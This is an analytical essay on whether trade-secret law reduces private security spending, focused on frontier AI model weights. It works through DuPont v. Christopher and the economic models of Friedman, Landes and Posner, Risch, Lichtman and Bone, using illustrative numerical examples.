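# Trade-Secret Law as a Substitute for Private Security Spending: The Case of Frontier Model Weights

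## Trade secrets, model weights and who pays for protection

A trade secret is information, such as a recipe, a customer list or a manufacturing process, that is worth money to its owner because competitors do not have it. Trade-secret law lets the owner sue people who steal the information or betray a confidence by passing it on. The owner can also protect the secret without relying on the law, by paying for locks, guards, encryption and background checks. The legal literature calls these measures "precautions" or "self-help".

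Owners pay for their own precautions, while taxpayers pay for the judges, police and prosecutors who enforce trade-secret law. Owners who sue also face large costs. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, writing in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), cites a 2021 survey that put the median cost of a trade-secret case at $4.5 million where more than $25 million was at stake. Some economists of law argue that good legal protection saves owners from overspending on precautions and so makes society richer. The weights of the most advanced AI models are a difficult case for that argument because they are extremely valuable, easy to use once stolen, and possibly dangerous to people with no stake in the company that made them.

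### What model weights are

AI models like those behind today's chatbots consist of a fixed structure, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called the weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives good answers, and the finished weights hold whatever the model has learned. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

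Producing the weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Mondaq's legal commentary *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* repeats a report that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, a figure that probably covers more than the training run.

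Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. They are a computer file, so a copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner still has the original. According to RAND, a thief who has the file needs only the hardware to run the model and the model's architecture. RAND priced the hardware in 2024 at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, is hard to keep secret, and can perhaps be inferred from them. The thief does not need the training data, the research staff or the months of computing.

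Developers that keep their weights secret usually sell access over the internet, where they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. They have none of these controls over a stolen copy, which makes it in one respect more useful than the access customers buy. Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, because a rival with the weights could sell the same service without having paid for the training. The public also has a reason to want secrecy, because a sufficiently capable model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Some developers publish their weights, and RAND notes that guarding particular copies is then pointless. The argument here concerns only developers that keep their weights secret.

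Weights are also easier to guard than most of an AI company's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. The files are also very large (terabytes, by RAND's estimate), which makes an unauthorized transfer easier to notice. Spending on security can therefore give weights real protection, so it matters whether the law encourages or discourages that spending.

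### What an owner has to prove

American owners can sue under state law, federal law or both. State law mostly follows the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model text from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that every state except New York has enacted in some version. In 2016, Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which let private owners sue under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Until then, only the government could enforce that statute.

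The two texts agree on the essentials. Under section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it passes two tests:

- The information has economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. (The uniform act asks for efforts that are "reasonable under the circumstances".)

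The owner must then show misappropriation, meaning that the defendant unlawfully acquired, disclosed or used the secret. Usually this involves improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy, or espionage "through electronic or other means". The list is open-ended, and in a well-known case a court extended it to photographing a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane. People who receive the secret indirectly are also liable if they knew or had reason to know that it reached them through someone else's wrongdoing. Acquisition is enough under both statutes, so a thief who copies the weights breaks the law even without running them. New York's common law is narrower and requires use.

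Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a competitor that trains an equally good model from scratch owes the first developer nothing. A harder case is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. Mondaq treats it as an open question whether this can count as misappropriation. But distillation leaves the weights on the owner's servers, and the concern here is someone taking the file.

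Model weights probably qualify as trade secrets if their owner has guarded them. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, calls them "very likely core AI trade secrets". Kirkland & Ellis, in the Chambers guide, find no special rules for AI, so the ordinary tests apply. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that trade secrecy is often the only form of intellectual property open to AI companies, and contrasts weights with code written by humans. But the case law is young, and Baake (2026), in *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem*, reports that courts increasingly face the question of whether AI models and algorithms can be trade secrets.

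### What a court can do

An owner who wins a lawsuit or persuades a prosecutor to act can hope for five kinds of remedy. The statute is chapter 90 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reproduces in its database of national laws.

- An injunction is a court order that forbids the defendant to take, use or disclose the secret, and it can also require active steps to protect it.
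- Damages cover the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the wrongdoer that the loss does not already count, or else a reasonable royalty.
- Enhanced damages, which the statute calls exemplary, let the judge add up to twice the ordinary award if the misappropriation was willful and malicious.
- Seizure, which only the federal act provides, allows a judge in extraordinary circumstances to have officers take property without warning the other side, so that the secret does not spread.
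- Criminal prosecution can bring up to 10 years in prison for commercial theft of a trade secret, and up to 15 years where the thief intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit.

Companies can also be prosecuted and fined up to a fixed sum or three times the stolen secret's value to them, whichever is greater. Prosecutors can often bring other charges, such as computer fraud and wire fraud (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

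Under Section 1836 of the U.S. Code, only "an owner of a trade secret" can bring a private claim, and damages are based on the owner's loss or the thief's gain. If a stolen model helps a criminal shut down a hospital, the hospital has no claim under this statute, and the owner's damages do not include the hospital's loss.

### Two claims about stronger protection

*The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law*, by the law professor Tun-Jen Chiang, proposes that the law's main economic purpose is to dissuade owners from inefficient self-help. On this view, which this report calls the savings argument, an owner who can rely on the courts has less need to spend heavily on security and can put the money to better use. Chiang finds that the usual theory, that trade-secret law exists to reward invention, explains the rules badly because it does not easily account for why an inventor must keep guarding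 a secret after making the invention, or why the law punishes only improper ways of getting it.

It rests on four premises, and each needs separate evidence.

1. Substitution: law and precautions are substitutes, so that owners with more legal protection take fewer precautions.
2. Waste: the precautions that owners give up were a waste from society's point of view.
3. Reach: the law can find and punish the people who are likely to steal the secret.
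4. Repair: if a theft happens anyway, money or an injunction makes good what was lost.

For a recipe or a customer list, all four are at least plausible. The thief is typically a departing employee or a local competitor, and the harm is lost sales, which a judge can put a figure on.

The opposing claim, the neglect objection, is that stronger legal protection lets frontier developers neglect their security, even though no court can repair a security failure. Part of the objection is a worry about moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A driver whose insurer will pay the full value of a stolen car has less reason to rent a locked garage. Similarly, a developer that expects a court to award it the full value of stolen weights has less reason to protect them.

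The rest of the objection concerns who gets hurt. A car theft mainly harms the driver or the insurer. A theft of weights can cause both a private loss to the developer and an external loss to everyone other than the developer and the thief. A self-interested developer will ignore the external loss, with or without legal protection for itself.

A hypothetical example shows how both claims can follow from the same behaviour. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $100 million and outsiders $1 billion, and a better security system costs $3 million a year. Without legal protection, the system cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. Legal protection deters some thieves, so the chance is 2% without the system and 0.5% with it.

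| Situation | Yearly chance of theft | Developer's expected cost, including security | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, no system | 5% | $5 million | $50 million |
| No law, system | 1% | $4 million | $10 million |
| Law, no system | 2% | $2 million | $20 million |
| Law, system | 0.5% | $3.5 million | $5 million |

Without the law, the developer buys the system, because $4 million is less than $5 million. With the law, it drops the system and its costs fall to $2 million. If nobody else stood to lose anything, that would be a clear gain of $2 million a year (leaving aside the cost of running the courts), and the savings argument would be right. But outsiders' expected loss has doubled, from $10 million to $20 million. On these figures the change does more harm than good once a theft would cost outsiders more than $200 million. The best outcome is to have both the law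 and the system, and the developer will not choose it unaided. (This is not moral hazard in the strict sense. The developer still bears its whole private loss, and relaxes because fewer thieves are trying.)

The neglect objection denies two of the four premises, waste and repair. If security spares outsiders a large loss, the spending that the law lets developers avoid would have been worthwhile. Legal remedies also cannot undo a leak. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Damages paid to the developer do not retrieve the copies. An injunction does little against strangers who have already downloaded them, and under the uniform act a court must end it on application once the secret has ceased to exist and any head start is gone.

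The most capable thieves may be foreign intelligence services, and the federal statute covers conduct abroad only if the offender is American or some act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States. But a developer that knows the law cannot reach a foreign spy has no reason to cut its security against that spy. The objection is strongest where the law reaches some thieves but not others. Strong remedies deter employees and domestic rivals, so the developer cuts back on security that had protected it against everyone, and thieves beyond the courts' reach find an easier target.

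The savings argument and the neglect objection also both depend on substitution, meaning that developers take fewer precautions when they have stronger legal protection. If they don't, the law neither saves them money nor makes them careless. This could easily be the case, because a developer may care far more about keeping its lead than about winning a lawsuit, or may buy extra security to pass the reasonable-measures test, which would make law and precautions complements.

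## DuPont v. Christopher and the cost of a roof

*E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970) arose after a photographer took pictures of a half-built chemical plant from the air. Judge Goldberg and two colleagues on the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had to decide whether the plant's owner could rely on trade-secret law instead of paying for a temporary roof. The case is more famous among scholars than among judges. Oswald (2020), in *The Role of "Commercial Morality" in Trade Secret Doctrine*, counted more than 250 citations by law-review writers but only about sixty published court opinions that cite it.

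### The flight and the lawsuit

In March 1969 the chemical company DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by an unpatented process. DuPont said it had developed the process through long and expensive research, and that the process gave it an advantage over other producers. The finished plant would hide much of the process, but parts of it were visible from directly above during construction. DuPont claimed a skilled person could work out the process from photographs.

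On March 19 Rolfe and Gary Christopher, father and son, took sixteen aerial photographs of the site for a client. The Los Angeles Times, in *Secret's Out*, describes a small, noisy plane circling in broad daylight, with identification numbers that led back to the photographers. By that afternoon DuPont's employees had noticed the plane, found out who was responsible and asked for the client's name. The Christophers refused to give it, and the client received the pictures.

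DuPont sued for damages and for orders barring the Christophers from taking more photographs or circulating the pictures any further. The Christophers answered that they had done nothing wrongful because they had stayed in public airspace, kept to aviation standards, broken no confidence and deceived nobody. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case and ordered them to name their client, but let them appeal before trial. The only question on appeal was whether DuPont's allegations, if true, amounted to a legal claim.

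The Fifth Circuit held that they did, and sent the case back. No court had yet found as fact that the photographs revealed the process, or that a roof would have been as expensive as the judges supposed. Goldberg did not estimate the cost of the roof or specify DuPont's existing precautions. *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret* (Winfrey, 1970) pointed out the second omission and guessed that the precautions were fences or similar barriers. No trial settled these questions. According to *The 50th Anniversary of E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (Oswald), both sides asked the trial court to dismiss the case, and the client's name never came out.

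### How the court reached the roof

No Texas court had ruled on aerial photography, so the Fifth Circuit had to predict what one would do. It started from a rule that the Texas Supreme Court had adopted from the Restatement of Torts (1939), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under that rule, people are liable for disclosing or using a secret if they discovered it by improper means, or if disclosing or using it breaks a confidence. Earlier cases had all involved a broken confidence, a trespass or some other illegal act. Goldberg reasoned that the words "improper means" would add nothing if liability always required a broken confidence.

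The means did not have to be illegal in themselves, either. The Institute's commentary listed wiretapping, eavesdropping "or other espionage" as examples, and its general test was whether conduct fell below "the generally accepted standards of commercial morality and reasonable conduct". Goldberg therefore saw no need to decide whether the flight had broken aviation rules. (Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, writes that the court acknowledged that the Christophers had broken no law, but Goldberg did not go quite that far.)

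The court also had to distinguish the flight from reverse engineering and independent discovery, which are lawful. Goldberg reasoned that a competitor using either method spends its own time and money on the discovery. It is not allowed to skip that work by taking the process without permission while the owner is making reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

The Christophers' best argument was that DuPont had been negligent in leaving the site open to the sky. Goldberg accepted that a company might have to put up ordinary fences and roofs. But he wrote that covering an unfinished plant would be "an enormous expense to prevent nothing more than a school boy's trick", and that owners did not have to build "an impenetrable fortress" or guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable" methods of espionage.

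The rule from *DuPont v. Christopher* also appears in the official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. *What Is "Misappropriation" of a Trade Secret?* notes that the comments use an aeroplane overflight as an example of conduct that is improper even though it is otherwise lawful.

### Commercial morality and the cost of precaution

Goldberg gave two justifications for this result without separating them. He argued from commercial morality that taking a secret by spying is a form of piracy, and that courts should not lower their standards because spying has become common. He also argued from the cost of precaution that courts should stop tolerating espionage when defences against it become so expensive that they discourage invention. He combined the two in his final rule, which forbids competitors to take a secret deviously when the owner has no reasonable defence available.

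The two justifications can conflict. If a competitor spies through a gap that the owner could have closed for a few dollars, the competitor has violated commercial morality, but the owner can't claim that precautions cost too much. Reverse engineering can be the opposite case, since it involves no deceit but may be very expensive to prevent. The owner's savings are a reason for liability only under the cost justification, and are a by-product if the law exists to uphold morality.

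Judges have not settled on a single purpose for trade-secret law. *What You Need to Know About Trade Secrets in 2024* quotes a 1974 Supreme Court decision, *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, that named both commercial ethics and the encouragement of invention as aims. But a Texas federal court, quoted in *Policy Background on Trade Secret Claims*, held that the law protects only against bad faith and reprehensible ways of learning a secret, and does not exist to encourage invention.

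Oswald found that commercial morality is difficult to apply because judges invoke it without defining it. She still thinks it useful because it directs attention to the defendant's behaviour and lets judges do justice between the parties. Lemley is more critical, arguing that judges who cannot explain why an act is wrong will end up relying on their impression of the defendant's intentions, and that companies may then avoid vigorous but honest competition. He does find a standard in the cost rationale, which compares the cost of protection with the cost of espionage, but considers it neither predictable nor easy to apply.

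### What the cost ground assumes

The comparison favoured DuPont because the roof was expensive and the flight was cheap. If spying on the plant had cost a rival as much as developing its own process, few rivals would have bothered, and DuPont would not have needed a roof or a lawsuit.

The site was also exposed for only a short time. Suppose a roof costs $3 million and lasts 30 years. It would cost about $100,000 per year of secrecy over a permanently open yard, ignoring interest, but the owner of a building site that will be open for one year would pay the whole $3 million for that year.

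A lawsuit was a plausible replacement for a roof because DuPont could find the photographers and a Texas court could give them orders. Goldberg's list of things that owners need not guard against is puzzling here because it includes undetectable espionage. It may be fair to excuse an owner for not building a roof if they could not have known about the spying, but that owner also has nobody to sue, so a lawsuit cannot replace the roof.

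Even in the Beaumont case, DuPont sued only after the photographs had reached the client. Goldberg held that DuPont could seek to stop the client from using them, but DuPont first had to learn who the client was.

The court considered only the costs to DuPont and other inventors. This made sense for methanol, where the likely victim of a theft was the company that owned the process, so the judges had no harm to outsiders to weigh against the price of the roof.

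The case is also weak evidence that companies take fewer precautions when they have legal protection. When DuPont left the site uncovered, no Texas court had ruled aerial photography improper. DuPont may have been relying on the general law of trade secrets, but it may instead have thought a roof was a bad investment regardless of the law, or never have thought about aeroplanes. In either of the last two situations, the law did not save it the price of a roof.

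### Changing the facts

If DuPont had designed the plant as a permanent open yard, the moral case against the photographers would be the same, but the cost argument would be weaker. DuPont could spread the price of a roof over many years, and it could hardly call an overflight unanticipated after leaving the process in view for years. A court might well decide that it had failed to take reasonable precautions. Model weights are more like the open yard than the building site, because they need protection for as long as they are valuable.

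DuPont's case would be weaker if a few thousand dollars' worth of tarpaulins could have hidden the important equipment, because a reasonable defence would then have been available and Goldberg's formula would no longer fit the facts. He discussed only a roof over the plant. At a trial, the Christophers could have argued that DuPont should have used tarpaulins, screens or a different order of construction, and DuPont could have explained why these would not have worked.

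Oswald asks in her law-review article how drones or satellite images from Google Earth might change the outcome. A private drone probably changes little, and in her anniversary article she treats drones and long lenses as modern versions of the same trick. DuPont would have a harder case over public satellite images, because someone who looks at a published map has not deceived anyone, and the company that made the map was not trying to steal a methanol process. A roof would cost as much as before, but DuPont could not sue everyone who looked at the picture instead of building one. The process might even stop qualifying as a trade secret if a competitor could readily work it out from the map.

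Lemley, citing the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, reports the more general concern that courts might not reach the same result today because technology has changed expectations of privacy. This concern also applies to the original flight, because an owner has more reason to plan for cameras overhead if people expect them.

If the aircraft had belonged to a foreign state, the spying would have been at least as objectionable as the Christophers', and a roof would have been no cheaper. But a Texas court would have had little chance of making a foreign government return the pictures or stop using the process, so DuPont would have had to pay for a roof or accept the risk. If it had built the roof, it would have gained much less from its right to sue local photographers, because the roof would have blocked their view too.

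### Bone's objection and the reply from cost

The law professor Robert Bone argued in 1998 that trade-secret law has no convincing justification separate from other areas of law, and that courts should limit protection mostly to contract. About fifteen years later, in *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law*, he answered his critics and remained sceptical. His objection clearly applies to *Christopher*, because DuPont had no contract with the photographers and the court allowed its claim without requiring a trespass, fraud or another established wrong.

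Lemley, drawing partly on Bone, argues that trade-secret law adds nothing to existing law if "improper means" covers only acts that are already illegal, such as trespass and theft. If it covers more, as most people think, courts need to explain why the additional acts are wrong, and calling them improper does not explain it. Bone thinks courts should not extend liability to strangers like the Christophers without a better reason.

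The cost of physical protection is a possible reason for liability. DuPont could ask its employees and contractors to sign secrecy agreements, but not every pilot who might fly over Beaumont. Its practical alternative to suing strangers was to build a physical barrier. Lemley argues that trade-secret law developed as a substitute for the physical and contractual restrictions that companies would otherwise impose. If he is right, liability can be justified even where the defendant has broken no contract and committed no other wrong, provided that the savings on those restrictions exceed the costs of litigation and lost competition.

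But an expensive precaution and a cheap intrusion cannot be enough for liability. Lemley points out that reverse engineering a chemical or walking through a competitor's shop to learn its prices can also be cheap ways to get information that is expensive to protect. Both are legal. A defender of the cost ground could reply that reverse engineering often takes long enough to leave the inventor with a head start, and that customers need to see prices. Goldberg wanted competitors to have "breathing room" to observe each other. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but to apply them a court must consider what the public gains from each way of getting information, and *Christopher* gives no method for doing so.

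Bone's objection matters less for model weights than for aerial photographs. Someone who steals weights will usually have to break into a computer system or betray an employer. Contract law and laws against hacking already forbid most of that conduct, whether or not *Christopher* was right about the photographers. Oswald found no other published case in the fifty years after *Christopher* that imposed liability on similar facts, where the defendant had broken no law, contract or confidence.

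## The economic argument that law saves spending on secrecy

In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) turned the reasoning about DuPont's roof into a general theory of trade-secret law. They approved of the DuPont decision because it saved money for both sides. DuPont's rival had spent resources on an aeroplane and a pilot's time only to move wealth from DuPont to itself. If rivals have to pay damages for spying, they have less reason to hire a pilot, and owners have less reason to build a roof.

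The same reasoning suggests where the law should stop. Friedman and colleagues argue that it forbids only the most expensive ways of uncovering a secret, which are expensive mainly because owners spend money defending against them. Reverse engineering is lawful partly because people who take a rival's product apart often learn enough to improve on it, and partly because a court would struggle to tell a copied design from an independent one. Competitors can often choose between theft and reverse engineering, so banning only theft pushes them towards the method that produces new knowledge.

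Later writers give the savings different weight. Lichtman (2004), in *How the Law Responds to Self-Help*, offers them as one reason to protect secrets that owners could guard themselves. His other reason is that guarding sometimes fails, which would lead companies to invest less in new information. Risch (2007), in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, calls the savings the law's primary benefit, but he also defends the law on the moral ground that people should own what their labour produces. Lemley is more interested in a consequence of the savings, that companies with legal protection can share more. Chiang gives the savings the most weight, treating them as the law's main purpose in *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law*, posted in March 2025. His argument would therefore be weakened most if owners turned out to spend as much with the law as without it.

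### The contest between owner and snooper

When an owner buys better locks, thieves have a reason to buy better tools, and the owner may then need even better locks. Lichtman calls this an arms race. In his version of the DuPont dispute, it starts with guards and a fence, moves on to aeroplanes, a tarpaulin and perhaps radar, and ends with satellite images and heat-sensitive cameras.

He also describes a real race from a baseball dispute in which he advised one side. Firms with buildings overlooking the Chicago Cubs' stadium sold rooftop seats and paid the team nothing. The Cubs put up a canvas windscreen that blocked several of the views, and the rooftop owners planned to raise their seats, though neither measure would have improved the baseball. A rumour spread that the team would respond with a giant balloon. The two sides eventually agreed to share the profits.

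Risch put numbers on a contest of this kind. Suppose a secret is worth $1,000 to its owner, but only $500 if a competitor also has it, in which case the competitor gains the other $500. Each side can spend $50, $100 or $150. The chance of a successful theft rises with the competitor's spending and falls with the owner's. Without trade-secret law, each side does best by spending $150 whatever the other does, and the competitor succeeds 55% of the time. On average the owner ends up with $575 and the competitor with $125, so the contest has used up $300 of the original $1,000. (Risch writes that the competitor does not recover its costs, but his formula has already subtracted them. The $125 is profit.)

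Risch then allows the owner to sue. An owner that has spent at least $100 on precautions has a 60% to 80% chance of catching the competitor and winning damages, compared with 30% to 40% for an owner that has spent $50. If the owner spends $100, the competitor would now lose money at every level of effort, so it leaves the secret alone. The owner therefore spends a third less than before, and the competitor spends nothing.

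This result depends on the remedy. Suppose the secret is worth $800 to the competitor, losing it costs the owner $500, and damages cover only the owner's loss. In Risch's example, both sides then go back to spending $150, as they did without the law. The saving returns if the competitor must also hand over its gains and pay legal fees. Risch's figures are invented, so they show only that the law can end this kind of contest if the remedies are strong enough.

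### Costs other than locks

Much of the cost of secrecy comes from running a business differently, which is less obvious than an expense such as a roof. Friedman and colleagues suggest that if courts refused to enforce employees' promises of secrecy, employers might split tasks among more people so that each knew less, or hire relatives who were less competent but more loyal. Relatives may be loyal out of affection, or because their family can punish betrayal in ways a former employer cannot. Lichtman adds pay schemes such as share options that vest only after years of service. These discourage employees from moving to jobs where they might be more productive.

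Risch describes firms that restrict copying so tightly that the information becomes much less useful, or that never let anyone assemble the whole secret in one place. He also argues that without trade-secret law, an owner would need a separate contract with every employee of a visiting vendor and every public official who might learn the secret at work.

Risch's most concrete example is a client that set up a development centre in China with fingerprint scanners, almost no internet access, filters on outgoing email, special locks on the computers, and disabled disc and portable drives. The client had not used these measures in the United States. According to Risch, the only difference in the client's reasoning was that it did not think it could enforce trade-secret rights in China.

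Secrecy can also prevent business deals. An inventor who wants to sell or license an idea usually has to reveal something about it first, and a buyer who has learned enough may decide not to pay. Lemley argues that legal protection makes these deals possible, so trade-secret law paradoxically leads to more disclosure. An AI developer could similarly refuse to let customers run its model on their own servers, or let only a handful of its researchers work directly with the weights. Both policies would make theft harder, but the first would lose sales and the second would slow research.

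Courts could not easily forbid wasteful practices like these one at a time. Lichtman points out that an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a firm had divided a task inefficiently or had hired someone's cousin for loyalty rather than skill. He suggests that the best available response may be to give owners a more attractive alternative, the right to sue.

### A model of the owner's choice

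Friedman and colleagues also wrote the owner's problem as an equation. A firm that loses its secret suffers a loss L. Theft or another legal wrong causes the loss with probability p, and accident or reverse engineering causes it with probability q. The firm spends x to reduce p and y to reduce q. Its total cost is:

(p + q − pq) × L + x + y

The part in brackets is the chance that the firm loses the secret in at least one of these ways. The firm should increase each kind of spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

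If the law punishes theft but not accidents or reverse engineering, fewer thieves will try, so the probability of theft (p) is lower at any level of spending on precautions against it (x). Friedman and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of x then achieves less, and conclude that the firm will reduce x. But even in this model, the firm spends more on precautions against accidents and reverse engineering (y), because it gains more from them when thieves are unlikely to take the secret.

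A simpler baseline example leaves out accidents and reverse engineering. Suppose a theft would cost the owner $1,000 million, and the owner spends x million dollars a year on security. The yearly chance of theft is:

t × 10 / (10 + x)

Here t is the chance of theft if the owner spends nothing. The first $10 million of spending cuts the chance to t/2 and the next $10 million cuts it to t/3, so each extra million reduces it by less than the one before.

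The owner wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, which is x + 10,000t / (10 + x). At any level of spending, an extra $1 million reduces the expected loss by about 10,000t / (10 + x)² million dollars. The owner should stop when this figure reaches one, which gives:

x = √(10 × t × 1,000) − 10

Suppose t is 0.36 without trade-secret law, and the law deters enough thieves to reduce it to 0.09. The middle row of the table shows the result if the owner keeps its old security budget after the law takes effect. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

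| Situation | t | Security spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.36 | 50 | 6% | 60 | 110 |
| Law, old budget | 0.09 | 50 | 1.5% | 15 | 65 |
| Law, best budget | 0.09 | 20 | 3% | 30 | 50 |

The law saves the owner $60 million a year in total, and both spending and theft fall. But $45 million of the saving comes from deterrence alone, and the owner would get it without changing its budget. By cutting the budget, the owner saves $30 million on security and accepts another $15 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $15 million. So the economy on precautions, which is what the theory emphasises, accounts for only a quarter of the owner's benefit. (The example leaves out whatever the thieves save by not trying.)

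At the owner's best budget, the chance of theft is √t / 10, so in this example a law that deters thieves always reduces theft, even after the owner cuts its security spending in response. The owner still suffers twice as many thefts as it would with the old budget. Spending less makes sense if the owner is the only victim, but it may not if outsiders lose too.

Spending falls because the formula multiplies the effects of law and security. The law cuts the chance of theft to a quarter at every level of spending, so an extra million dollars of security is worth only a quarter as much. Friedman and colleagues accept that public and private efforts could in theory reinforce each other, but they think this unlikely.

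The law seems quite likely to increase spending on some precautions. A camera or an access log is more useful to an owner who can sue the person it identifies. Risch, following the legal scholar Vincent Chiappetta, expects the law to shift spending from prevention towards detection. In Risch's tables, an owner that has spent more on precautions also has a better chance of winning in court. The owner spends $100 when its competitor has spent $50, partly because this helps it win. If its chance of winning were 70% at every level of spending, it would do better to spend $50.

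### What contract and tort already save

The economic argument for trade-secret law can count only the savings that other laws do not already provide. Bone, who would rely mostly on contract law, thinks other laws already provide most of the savings. As Risch reports Bone's argument, an owner could sue a person who broke a promise of secrecy and a third party who interfered with the contract, and these claims would cover nearly all misappropriation.

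If Bone is right, the saving in the baseline example is too large. Suppose contracts and laws against hacking had already reduced t from 0.36 to 0.16. The owner would then spend $30 million a year, with a 4% chance of theft and a total cost of $70 million. Trade-secret law that reduced t further to 0.09 would cut spending by $10 million instead of $30 million, and total cost by $20 million instead of $60 million.

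Risch replies that the other laws leave gaps. A claim for interference with contract requires intent to disrupt the contract, which is hard to prove against a new employer if the employee had already left the old one. A company that receives a secret may not know that anyone promised to keep it. Someone who takes a disk may owe only the value of the disk, and a former employee may have too little money to pay a judgment. A competitor that faced no liability could then profit from bribing employees, and owners would respond by adding security.

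These gaps matter for model weights because a stolen file can pass through several companies, and the later ones may have no contract with the developer and no part in the hacking. Trade-secret law adds the most protection where it makes those later companies liable, because a thief gains less from a file that no established company will risk using.

### Whether the contest stops

Bone also questioned whether the law reduces precautions at all. Risch describes Bone's game-theoretic model, in which owners may take more or fewer precautions once they have trade-secret protection. Which they do depends on how much each side's spending affects the chance of theft.

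A standard economic model of a contest shows how the law can increase precautions. Suppose the thief's chance of success equals the thief's share of the two sides' total spending, and a theft would cost the owner $100 million. The table shows what each side spends in equilibrium, in millions of dollars, as the law reduces the thief's expected gain from a successful theft.

| Thief's expected gain from success | Thief spends | Owner spends | Combined spending |
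|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 25 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

At first the thief is so determined that the owner finds it too expensive to keep up. As the law weakens the thief's incentive, security becomes more effective and the owner buys more of it. The owner's spending falls again only when the thief has much less to gain. The combined spending of owner and thief falls throughout, so the law can reduce waste even while it leads the owner to spend more. This supports the claim that trade-secret law saves resources, but not the claim that it does so by replacing precautions.

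Thieves can also respond to the law by hiding better. Lichtman doubts that DuPont's rival would have given up after losing the case, since it could have hired a faster or higher-flying aeroplane. Risch replies that juries may treat elaborate concealment as evidence of wrongdoing, and that a competitor that fears a lawsuit has more reason to choose reverse engineering, independent development or a licence. He also thinks the law is worthwhile even if it reduces spending only in some industries, because owners elsewhere can keep relying on security.

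The reply about lawful alternatives is weaker for frontier models because training a comparable model costs so much. As that cost rises, a thief can spend more on stealing the weights and concealing the theft while still saving money.

Society also may not gain every time an owner's costs fall. Friedman and colleagues point out that L is a private loss, and that consumers may benefit if a competitor uses the stolen information to offer lower prices or better products. The competitor's gain can offset part of the owner's loss, although theft also weakens the incentive to invent. Lichtman adds that some arms races have useful side effects. He thinks the fight over online copying led many talented young people to work on new network designs, and that society might not otherwise have had their help.

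### More secrets, or weaker defences

The baseline example holds the number of secrets fixed, but stronger protection could also encourage companies to keep more of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy*, an overly robust law could promote investment in security measures that are costly and socially inefficient. For example, if the law makes secrecy more attractive, some inventors will pay to protect secrets they would otherwise have patented. A patent holder publishes the invention and so does not have to hide it. Friedman and colleagues explain that secrecy avoids the fixed cost of a patent application but adds the cost of preventing disclosure.

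In the baseline example, the law cuts spending on each secret from $50 million to $20 million. Total spending would still rise if the number of such secrets grew to more than two and a half times its old level.

AI developers are less likely to be choosing between secrecy and patents, since trade secrecy may be the only intellectual property protection available for weights. But they can choose between secrecy and publication. If good legal protection persuaded a developer to keep its weights secret when it would otherwise have published them, the law would create a new need for security. Developers probably have stronger reasons for secrecy than trade-secret law, such as the revenue from selling access.

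Fishman and Varadarajan (2024) propose narrowing trade-secret protection by requiring investment from the person who claims the secret. They consider the inefficiencies of self-help as a possible objection. A company that had obtained valuable information with little investment would have no legal protection, so it might spend more on guarding the information. The rule would matter little to a frontier developer, which can easily show that it invested in training its model.

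Precautions may also be becoming less effective for reasons unrelated to trade-secret law, because digital copies are easy to make and spread quickly over networks. This could increase the law's savings or eliminate them. Suppose the owner in the baseline example needed $90 million, rather than $10 million, to halve the chance of theft. It would spend $90 million a year without the law and nothing with it. But if halving the chance took $360 million, the owner would spend nothing with or without the law, so the law would still deter thieves but would not reduce security spending. Weights probably don't fit this second case, because they are comparatively easy to guard.

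### The missing measurements

The claim that owners spend less on secrecy when the law is stronger has to be tested empirically. Friedman and colleagues ended their article by suggesting a comparison with Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, where they said trade-secret law was weaker than in the United States. If their theory was right, firms in those countries should have had higher costs of protecting information. Besen and Raskind (1991) were less optimistic about the efficiency of intellectual property law, and wrote that establishing either view would require more empirical analysis. In 2007, Risch was still calling for empirical study of Bone's and Lichtman's objections.

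Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Risch tested whether security spending falls when trade-secret law becomes stronger. Their substitution premise therefore rests on models and examples. The Chinese development centre is the most direct example, but it is one company's decision as reported by its lawyer. The company may also have expected more attempts at theft in China for reasons unrelated to the courts.

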